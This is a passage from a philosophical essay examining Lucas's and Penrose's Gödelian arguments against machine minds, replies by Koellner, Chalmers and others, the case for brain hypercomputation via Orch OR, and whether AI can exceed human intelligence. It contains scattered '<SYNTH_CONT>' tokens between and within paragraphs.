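The weak point is the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) includes the theorem that Peano arithmetic proves this conditional too. To go beyond the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent.

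It seems easy to know that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since its axioms look obviously true and Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent by methods that go beyond it. But Lucas needs people to know that whatever system is equivalent to their own reasoning is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if such a system exists and is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, we should expect to be able to prove that its Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, but not that the system is consistent. Since the system might be as complex as a brain, our inability to prove its consistency would not be surprising.

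It can be hard to tell whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain test, which a computer can carry out for any given number. Suppose we add the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If it is false, some number fails the test, Peano arithmetic can prove that it fails, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, all the system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent. In 2018 nobody could prove or disprove the hypothesis, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

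Lucas might answer that an ideal mathematician, with unlimited time, could find out. Koellner replies that someone who could do this for every formal system would also know, for every program, whether it ever halts. No Turing machine can do that, so crediting people with this ability assumes what Lucas set out to prove.

### Lucas's answers to Putnam and Benacerraf

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas had confused two claims. A person can see that if F is consistent, G is true, but it does not follow that if F is consistent, the person can see that G is true. Similarly, you know that if your lottery ticket matches the draw, you have won, but even if it matches, you can't know you have won until you learn the result.

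In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect read to a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) replied that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. Anyone who says that a particular machine is equivalent to a mind should be able to say whether it would ever affirm its Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and so a poor model of a mind. If it would not, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and Lucas can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

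This answer doesn't solve the problem. Whether the machine would ever affirm its Gödel sentence is as hard to determine as whether it is consistent, and the mechanist may not know. If the mechanist does know and tells Lucas, the comparison is unfair unless the machine gets the same information. Given the premise that F is consistent, the machine can derive G in one step from the conditional it has already proved. Lucas would say that the extra premise makes it a different machine, but the premise also added to what Lucas knew.

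The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that the mechanist need not specify the machine. Lucas called that position vacuous, because someone who presents a black box and forbids anyone to look inside has given no reason to think it contains a machine. Lucas is right that the mechanist needs evidence, but a claim can have content without naming an example. A locksmith can know that one of a thousand keys opens a door without knowing which. Similarly, Chalmers's emulation argument gives reasons to think that some program would behave like a given brain, without specifying the program.

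Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything. He added that a machine that corrected its mistakes would do so by fixed rules and would still have a Gödel sentence. This last conclusion does not follow, because the theorem in its usual form covers systems whose theorems stay proved. If a machine can later withdraw any statement, as a person can, the statements it eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system.

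Chalmers defends AI by arguing that people may be equivalent to a sound system that they cannot recognise as sound. He does not want the defence to depend on human error. If unsound human reasoning were the only answer to the Gödelian argument, there would be some part of people's arithmetical ability that no sound system could match, and he finds this implausible.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had seen this possibility before Lucas wrote. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. No proof a human mind could conceive would settle an absolutely unsolvable problem.

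In Koellner's reconstruction, the argument assumes an idealised human mind that proves only truths. If some machine produces exactly the statements that this mind could ever prove, then the machine also produces only truths, so by Gödel's theorem it misses at least one true statement of arithmetic. The mind therefore cannot prove that statement either. It also cannot prove the statement's negation, which is false, so it can never settle whether the statement is true.

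Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He did not think he could prove either claim, but he hoped that a better understanding of certain paradoxes about truth and related concepts would one day yield "a clear proof that mind is not machine".

To find out how much the incompleteness theorems establish, Koellner states explicit assumptions about the ideal mind. He assumes that it can prove every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what it has proved. He also assumes that it proves only truths, and that whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can. These assumptions are generous, since most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants Lucas this much because it is more telling if the argument still fails.

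William Reinhardt showed that these assumptions, together with standard axioms for arithmetic and truth, imply Gödel's disjunction. He also proved that no ideal mind of this kind could know of a particular Turing machine that it was equivalent to that machine. But the assumptions allow the mind to be equivalent to some Turing machine, and Timothy Carlson later proved that they even allow it to know this, as long as it doesn't know which machine.

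Lucas's conclusion therefore cannot follow from these assumptions. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose were misled by how similar it sounds to the true claim that the mind cannot know itself to be any particular machine. The mind could still be a machine without being able to know which one.

### Penrose's two arguments

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose used Gödel's theorem in two arguments that human understanding is not computable. He inferred that physics must include processes that no computer can simulate.

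One version of the argument starts from the claim that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this claim but points out that they might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose tried to rule out that possibility by treating the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules. He argued that mathematicians would surely recognise their own axioms as true and their own rules as valid, and would then know that the whole system was sound.

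Chalmers answers that a program equivalent to a brain might instead take in a statement, run an enormous calculation and output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they were valid.

In his reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) called such an algorithm very far-fetched, though he conceded that he had not shown it to be logically impossible. He argued that it would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and that skill at such questions cannot have helped our remote ancestors to survive. He thought it more likely that evolution favoured a general capacity to understand, which he took to be non-computable. But a general capacity could also be computable. Evolution might have favoured an algorithm for reasoning about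 tools, animals and other people that turned out to work for set theory as well.

Penrose also considered robots that learn through artificial neural networks. Their final programs might be unfathomable, but their builders would know the procedure that produced them, and he argued that people could use this procedure to construct a formal system for the robots' mathematics. Today's language models are similar in that engineers know how they train a model but cannot easily read what it has learned. But engineers can know how they made a system without knowing that everything it asserts is true. Penrose argued at length that the robots could weed out their own errors, but his argument still requires them to be certain that all the remaining assertions are true.

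His other argument, which he regarded as the book's central new one, does not depend on inspecting the system. Imagine a mathematician, Maria, who is considering some formal system, F. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me.
2. I trust those methods, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F⁺ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. If the supposition is true, F⁺ is sound as well.
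3. So, on this supposition, the Gödel sentence of F⁺ is true.
4. F⁺ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition, and F⁺ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from the supposition.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my methods. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers presented the argument as if Maria had to know that F was equivalent to her. Penrose replied that she only has to suppose this, which makes his conclusion stronger. Both versions avoid the gap in Lucas's argument, because Maria relies only on trust in her own methods and doesn't have to examine F and find it consistent.

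### Trusting one's own reasoning

Chalmers thinks this trust is the real problem. He shows that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even if we assume nothing about machines. Consider the sentence "Maria is not certain of this sentence". If she is certain of it, it is false, and she is certain of a falsehood. So if her certainties are all true, she is not certain of it, and the sentence is true. Maria can follow this reasoning, so if she is certain that her certainties are all true, she becomes certain of the sentence, which makes it false.

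The contradiction arises whether Maria is a computer, a brain or an immaterial soul. Penrose attributes his contradiction to the assumption that F captures her methods, but her certainty that she is sound is enough to produce one. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain that they are.

Penrose answers that the contradiction depends on letting Maria hold beliefs about any subject. He restricts the argument to statements that a particular Turing machine will never halt. Chalmers's sentence is not such a statement, so Maria is not allowed to assert it. Penrose describes a being that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true, and that being could trust itself without contradiction.

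He seems to be right about that being. But Maria also has to reason from the supposition that F captures her methods, and this supposition is about what she can prove, not about whether a program halts. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument requires concepts of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves. Such concepts generate paradoxes like "this sentence is false", so logicians have to restrict the rules for using them. Koellner finds that Penrose's argument is invalid in one natural system of such rules. Gödel's disjunction is still provable there, but neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted.

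Others have tried to repair the argument. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can formalise it straightforwardly. The paper finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but concludes that the resulting argument is implausible because it relies on a pathological feature.

*Non-computability of human intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) uses only Turing machines and a weaker assumption about human soundness. A dialogue in the paper shows what goes wrong in the simple version of the argument. An experimenter hands a man the description of a Turing machine and tells him that it computes all his answers. The man says that he is sound, so the machine must be sound if it computes his answers. He then constructs its Gödel statement. The experimenter asks whether he will assert that statement. He can't, because he doesn't know that the machine computes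 his answers and so doesn't know that it is sound.

Savelyev's theorem is that at least some person, in a certain simple set-up, cannot be both computable and sound in a specific sense. A defender of AI can accept this and deny that people are sound in that sense. Savelyev adds that the result is compatible with what he takes to be Turing's view, that for any human experimenter and any limited time, somebody could build a machine that passes for human. That view is closer to what the equivalence premise requires, since the premise concerns performance, not a mathematical difference that might never show up in anyone's work.

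### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

Feferman rejected Penrose's argument but still considered computational models of the mind extremely implausible, for reasons that had nothing to do with Gödel. He wrote that mathematicians find proofs by "a marvelous combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", not by working through every possible proof. He agreed with Penrose that this process needs understanding, and he thought that machines could not share that understanding. Unlike Lucas's argument, this view can be compared with what machines have since done.

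On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge's files also prove a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

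The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Another of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution to that problem in September 2026, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

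None of this refutes Lucas. Every statement proved in Lean is a theorem of one formal system, Lean's built-in logic. If that logic is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that no Lean program will ever prove, even if it settles many famous conjectures. Lucas said in 1961 that machines might reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, and denied only that one machine could reproduce every piece.

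The proofs count more heavily against Feferman's view that machines cannot share in mathematical insight, because proving the Riemann hypothesis was as clear a case as any of work that seemed to require it. By Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result shows that a machine can contribute an important idea to a problem that mathematicians had not solved on their own, though not that a machine could have found the proof without a mathematician. On the behavioural standard, it doesn't matter whether Claude understood its suggestion.

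The proof also changes Koellner's example. Mathematicians now know that adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system, because the hypothesis is true. Lucas's argument relied on the claim that people can recognise consistency where a machine cannot, but here people learned that the system was consistent with a machine's help. Machines still can't have a general method for recognising consistency, because the halting problem is undecidable, but neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that people have one.

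Lucas also assumed that a person could follow the reasoning and see that the conclusion was true. Nobody has yet done this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out on the day of the announcement that people still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. They rely on computers to check the 17 million lines that lead to that statement.

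## Whether brains exceed Turing machines, and whether it would matter

Lucas and Penrose tried to prove from Gödel's theorem that minds can do what no Turing machine can. The proofs fail, but the conclusion could still be true, because what a brain can compute depends on physics as well as logic. Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can, such as the answer to every case of the halting problem. If brains do this, no ordinary computer could emulate one exactly, and the equivalence premise would lose its strongest support. But this alone would not show that people will stay ahead of AI.

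### What the physics would have to be like

One way to hypercompute would be to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. A machine that took half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running a program and switching on a lamp if the program halts. If the lamp were still off after one second, the program would never halt. No known process speeds up like this. By the 150th step, each step would take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists have no accepted theory of what happens on that scale.

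A less extravagant possibility is that a law of nature has consequences that no Turing machine can calculate, as Penrose hopes. Another is that some physical quantity has infinitely many digits that a brain could use.

An uncomputable process in the brain would not be enough by itself to let the brain compute more than a Turing machine can. If a radioactive source produced an endless random sequence of 0s and 1s, the chance that any Turing machine prints exactly that sequence would be zero, because there are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers and far more infinite sequences than that. But the sequence wouldn't answer any question. If a machine that tosses fair coins gives the right answer more than half the time, a Turing machine can always find that answer by working through the possible runs of tosses until one answer accounts for more than half of them. So random events add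 nothing to what a Turing machine can compute. A hypercomputing brain would need a process whose uncomputable output depends on the question in the right way, and some means of putting questions in and reading answers out.

### Why a quantum brain would not be enough

People who think the brain exceeds a computer often appeal to quantum mechanics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, described by two numbers that determine the probability of measuring each value. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, and each step of a quantum computation changes them by fixed rules of arithmetic. A Turing machine can apply those rules to any desired precision and calculate the probability of every result. When Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, he noted that its remarkable abilities did not include computing functions that no Turing machine can compute.

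Qubits are hard to simulate on an ordinary computer because describing their state takes so many numbers. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers may therefore be far faster at some jobs, such as finding the prime factors of large numbers. If the brain were a quantum computer, simulating it on ordinary hardware might be intractable, but engineers could run the simulation on a quantum computer instead.

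Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, claims that a device using repeated quantum measurements can compute sequences that no Turing machine can. If the measurement results are random, as they are in standard quantum mechanics, this is the same case as the radioactive source.

Biology contains quantum effects. Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, count certain enzymes among the best-established cases. In these enzymes, hydrogen nuclei tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it. But chemists model tunnelling with the standard equations of quantum mechanics, so it is not evidence of hypercomputation.

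### The Penrose–Hameroff proposal

Penrose therefore needed new physics. On the textbook account, a superposition lasts until somebody measures it, then collapses at random into one definite outcome. Penrose proposes that gravity causes collapse even without a measurement. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two different ways, and he argues that such a state is unstable. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give its expected lifetime as t = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger mass in superposition therefore collapses sooner.

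Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff located this process in microtubules, hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. According to their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins in the brain's neurons enter a joint superposition and carry out a quantum computation until gravity collapses the superposition. The result influences how the neurons behave. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński present this as a way to supply the "non-computational element" that Penrose thinks human understanding must have. Orch OR is mainly a theory of consciousness, but only its claim about computation matters for whether AI will surpass people.

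The more tubulins take part, the sooner collapse occurs. Hagan and his co-authors calculate half a second for 10⁹ tubulins. In their review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) report that the theory originally required 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, for a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which matches a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. Since 2014, defenders have also proposed collapses after about 10⁻⁷ seconds, which would need about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

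A Turing machine can calculate ħ/E, so the uncomputable part would have to be which outcome the superposition collapses to. Penrose thinks this outcome is neither random nor computable, but he has no equations for it. Curceanu and colleagues point out that he has proposed how long a superposition should last, but no law for how it evolves. The argument that the brain is a hypercomputer therefore depends on a physical theory that does not yet exist.

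### Tegmark's estimate and the reply

Orch OR also needs superpositions to survive in a warm, wet brain. A superposition lasts only until its surroundings carry away information about which state the object is in, a process physicists call decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimated how fast this would happen.

Tegmark began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A nearby water molecule has a wavelength of only about 0.03 nanometres, short enough that a single collision would reveal which side an ion was on and destroy its superposition. With a million ions exposed to collisions, Tegmark found that the neuron's superposition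 would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical excitation in a microtubule, he got about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes he compared these with take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the superposition in the microtubule would be too brief by a factor of at least ten billion.

Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about neurons, since Orch OR doesn't put them in superpositions of firing and not firing. But they said his model of microtubules differed from theirs. In his formula, survival time is inversely proportional to the distance between the superposed positions, and he had assumed a distance of at least 24 nanometres, the diameter of a microtubule. In Orch OR, the atomic nuclei in each tubulin are displaced by only about their own width, some ten million times less. Hagan and colleagues also objected that his formula makes superpositions last longer as the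 temperature rises, when heat should destroy them sooner. After correcting for distance and for the electrical properties of tubulin, they got a survival time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

The correction for distance is reasonable if Tegmark analysed a process that Orch OR does not propose. Even so, a superposition that lasts 10⁻⁴ seconds would end long before a collapse due at 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues extend the time to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second by supposing that the water around microtubules is unusually ordered, that the cell's energy supply maintains this order faster than decoherence disrupts it, and that a gel of another protein extends the protected region. Even a tenth of a second is shorter than the half-second they calculate for 10⁹ tubulins.

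The later version of the theory requires superpositions to last much less time, but each must include far more matter. By Ma and Wang's figures, 10¹⁵ tubulins are about one ten-thousandth of the brain's total, or the number in at least ten million neurons.

Other physicists have criticized both sides. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that the Penrose–Hameroff model is incompatible with decoherence. But they also think Tegmark was wrong to reject every kind of quantum brain based on a few specific cases, and they dispute parts of the reply to him.

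### What the experiments measured

Experiments bear on two separate parts of the proposal, gravitational collapse and quantum effects in microtubules.

Physicists have tested a close relative of Penrose's idea about collapse. Lajos Diósi independently reached the same formula for the lifetime and added equations in which random noise produces the collapse. The noise would also jostle charged particles, making them give off faint radiation. In 2021, a team working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that about 62 days of measurements with a germanium detector showed no convincing sign of this radiation.

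The predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. The team concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the value that Penrose's reasoning gives for germanium. At Penrose's value, the radiation would have been more than a thousand times stronger than the limit allows. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for X-rays with a liquid-xenon dark-matter detector and raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

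Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and members of the 2021 team, stress that this rules out only Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's value for R₀. Penrose's formula does not predict any radiation without further equations, so nobody has tested it yet. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model of gravitational collapse that has no such noise, so the limits do not apply to it.

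Detecting the radiation would not have helped the case for hypercomputation, because collapse is random in Diósi's equations. A detection would have shown only that nature has another source of random numbers.

The work on microtubules is mostly about light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In one experiment, researchers measured how far the absorbed energy spread along microtubules in solution. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane. Ma and Wang think the distance is hard to explain if the energy hops at random from one molecule to the next. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres long, and Orch OR needs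 billions of tubulins to act together.

A second group reported that large numbers of tryptophans in microtubules emit light cooperatively, an effect called superradiance. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) describes simulations of such networks over picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In a perfectly regular microtubule, the superradiant state was coherent across the whole structure. When the simulation included irregularities in structure and energy, the coherence broke up into separate patches.

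Other researchers have tested the link with anaesthesia in live animals. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and timed how long each could still turn over from its back under isoflurane. The rats lasted 69 seconds longer on average than they had before the drug. Growing tolerance to isoflurane may explain some of this increase, since all the sessions with the drug came after those without it. Khan and colleagues cautiously estimate that tolerance added about 40 seconds. However, four other rats that never received the drug also lasted 69 seconds longer by the end of a longer series of sessions. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the effect.

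These results suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they don't show that quantum effects are involved. Microtubules also carry materials inside neurons and help connections between neurons to change, and a drug that interfered with those functions might also alter the response to an anaesthetic.

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, one of Khan's co-authors, makes the defenders' case in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). He cites the anaesthesia results, the optical experiments and evidence of an entangled state in living human brains that varies with consciousness and memory performance. Particles are entangled when their quantum states are linked in a way that no ordinary shared history explains. If all this evidence is sound, the brain uses quantum effects more than most biologists suppose. But entanglement is part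 of ordinary quantum mechanics, and a Turing machine can calculate its effects.

Gassab and colleagues call microtubules "an interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate" and consider it speculative that they support quantum computation on the scale of thought. Even a sympathetic paper, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, lists direct measurements of quantum coherence in microtubules as work still to be done.

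### Networks with infinitely precise values

A brain might also hypercompute without quantum mechanics, if it used quantities that vary continuously. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied idealised neural networks whose connections have numerical strengths, called weights. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if the weights are fractions, but they can compute more if the weights can be any real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

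The extra power comes from answers stored in a weight's digits. Number all computer programs, and let w be a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A network with w as a weight can solve the halting problem by reading these digits, which it does by repeatedly doubling w and removing the whole-number part. If w begins 0.101 in binary, the first doubling gives 1.01, so the first digit is 1. Removing the 1 and doubling again gives 0.1, so the second digit is 0, and the next doubling shows that the third digit is 1.

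Noise removes this advantage, because each doubling also doubles any error in w. An error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the whole range after ten doublings, so only about the first ten digits are readable. Reading the hundredth digit would require w to be precise to about one part in 10³⁰.

Neurons are far less precise than that. Tegmark's neuron moves about a million ions each time it fires. If that count varies randomly by about its square root, as counts of independent events do, the error is about a thousand ions, or one part in a thousand. In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved more generally that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such networks to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, which is weaker than a Turing machine.

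There is also no obvious way for a brain to acquire the right weight. Anyone setting w correctly would already need to know which programs halt, and learning or evolution could adjust it only as finely as its effects on behaviour allowed. Hagan and colleagues mention continuous quantities as another possible route to non-computation, but they think it cannot work at the connections between neurons, where cells release their chemical signals in discrete packets.

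### Bringsjord against Chalmers

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in his commentary on Chalmers's article that the theory of computation refutes the case for superintelligence. His two arguments concern Turing-level systems, which can compute only what Turing machines can, and super-Turing systems, which can hypercompute, meaning they can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

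His main argument is that no Turing-level system can create a super-Turing one. If the first human-level AI is an ordinary computer program, all its successors will be Turing-level too, so the series never reaches superintelligence. His secondary argument is that people are super-Turing and AI is confined to the Turing level, so AI cannot even match people.

Chalmers made two replies to each argument. Against the first, he denied that intelligence depends on computational class. If people are Turing-level systems, so are mice and apes, yet mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any person is near the upper limit for Turing-level systems, so a system may be able to far exceed Einstein's intelligence without hypercomputation.

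His next reply was that a Turing-level AI might be able to build a super-Turing machine. The theory of computation limits what a program can work out from its own resources and digital inputs, but not what it can assemble with physical equipment. A robot arm running a very simple program could put together a Geiger counter, although no program could predict the counter's clicks. Similarly, an AI that found an uncomputable process in nature might build a device around it.

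Chalmers responded to the secondary argument by saying that there is little reason to think people are super-Turing. Bringsjord had relied elsewhere on arguments from Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks these arguments fail.

The fourth reply starts from the assumption that people are super-Turing. If they are also natural systems, some uncomputable process in nature underlies their intelligence, and Chalmers saw no obvious reason why engineers could not use that process in an artificial system. This reply is the most useful for defending the equivalence premise because it works even if Penrose is right about the brain. Most of the optical evidence for quantum effects in microtubules comes from samples prepared in laboratories, so if those effects turned out to be the source of human insight, researchers would already know how to produce them outside a brain.

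Bringsjord could avoid the fourth reply by denying that people are natural systems. But he would then need an argument that something non-physical affects what brains do, which the theory of computation cannot provide.

### Any finite behaviour fits in a table

Using hypercomputation to protect the human lead has a more basic problem, which is that only functions with infinitely many cases can be uncomputable. For any finite list of programs, some Turing machine correctly prints whether each one halts, because it can contain the list of answers. This machine exists even if we don't know which one it is.

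The same holds for human behaviour. A person lives for a limited time and can distinguish only a limited number of inputs, since noise blurs very small differences. In principle, a finite table could list every possible history of inputs with a suitable response to each. A Turing machine using this table would behave as well as the person for a whole lifetime. So no finite test could prove that a brain hypercomputes, and for every finite task there is a program that can do it.

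Nobody could build the table, because it needs an entry for every possible message. For messages of 1,000 characters, each of which can be any of 30 symbols, that means 30¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The table shows only that the practical issue is efficiency. A defender of hypercomputation has to claim that the brain's special process gives good answers quickly where every program would be too large or too slow.

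Bringsjord has made a related point that is better than either of his arguments against Chalmers. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he criticises predictions of a singularity that rely on faster hardware, and says "The hard thing is finding out what those processes are". Faster hardware helps only once somebody has found a good process to run on it. But ordinary programs also have to be found, and AI developers have been finding better ones without any new physics.

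There is little sign that people have the kind of shortcut a defender needs. Kreisel's result means that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if a certain program that searches for a counterexample never halts. Someone who could tell whether any given program halts could therefore have settled the hypothesis easily, but mathematicians had no proof until 2026, when they had an AI's help. Penrose could reply that the mind's uncomputable ability is much narrower than this, but a narrower ability would also give people less of an advantage.

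### Four conditions

For hypercomputation to keep people ahead of AI, four things must all be true:

1. Brains use a process that no Turing machine can carry out.
2. The process improves people's performance at tasks that matter.
3. Machines cannot use the same process.
4. Greater speed or scale cannot make up for the lack of it.

Suppose each of the four claims has a probability of one half, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/16, which is about 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real probabilities, and the calculation shows only how demanding it is to need all four at once.

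The defenders' best answer is that the last three conditions are very likely if the first is true. Evolution is unlikely to have preserved such a delicate process in the brain unless it made animals more successful. Engineers may be unable to control a process that no program can predict. And if the process does something uncomputable, a faster computer will not reproduce it in general. If the first condition has a probability of one half and each of the others has a probability of nine-tenths, the product rises to about 36 per cent. Defenders can add that physicists still don't know how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, so it would be rash to rule out uncomputable physics.

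That answer depends mostly on the first condition, which has the least support. It requires a law of physics that nobody has written down and quantum states that last longer, or extend further, than any experiment on microtubules has shown. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022), written for a debate with Bringsjord, argues that whether thinking is computable is a logical or mathematical question, and no argument that it is uncomputable has won general acceptance. If the first condition has a probability of 1 in 20 and the others stay at nine-tenths each, the product is less than 4 per cent.

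Nine-tenths also seems too high for the other conditions. The second and fourth are hard to reconcile with the AI-assisted proofs of 2026, because mathematics is where Penrose expected uncomputable insight to matter most, and the AI systems ran on ordinary computers. The third has to hold permanently, because the process would stop protecting the human lead once engineers learned to use it, even if that took five centuries. Surpassing people requires AI to be ahead at nearly all cognitive tasks, not every one, so the process would also have to give people a lasting advantage at a substantial share of them.

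## Whether the human level is a ceiling, and whether people could keep up

The extension premise would be false if engineers matched the human brain and then found that they could go no further, or if people improved as fast as their machines.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues in three steps that engineers can go past the human level:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
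2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce a system more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is by definition one that people can easily improve, so the second and third steps follow, and the argument depends on the first.

A team that has trained a network to the human level can train a larger one, use better data or improve the learning algorithm, and each change directly affects what the system can do. Biological reproduction and brain copying offer no such controls. Chalmers thinks brain emulation would still help people find an extendible method, because researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, put large groups of them to work, or modify them.

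The definition contains a hidden prediction that the method will keep responding to improvement above the human level. Its record below that level can't prove this, since a method can respond to improvement for years and then stop. One reason for doubt is that language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people might never exceed them. Developers partly address this by also training models on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and rewarding whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

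### What happened in chess and Go

In chess and Go, programs passed the human level and kept improving. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, compares Komodo, the leading chess program of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their Elo ratings, which summarise past results, were 3358 and 2882. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the expected ratio of the two players' scores by ten, so Komodo's lead of 476 gives a ratio of about 15.5 to 1, or 94 per cent of the total score. If Komodo had a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

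DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. By October 2017 DeepMind had a successor that learned only by playing against itself and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil.

Branwen suggests that such advances surprise people because the range of human ability is narrow. Programs below that range all look bad, so observers miss the trend, and a modest further improvement then takes a program from below the range to above it. For a time, a person working with a chess program could still improve its play, but by 2018 such help made no difference.

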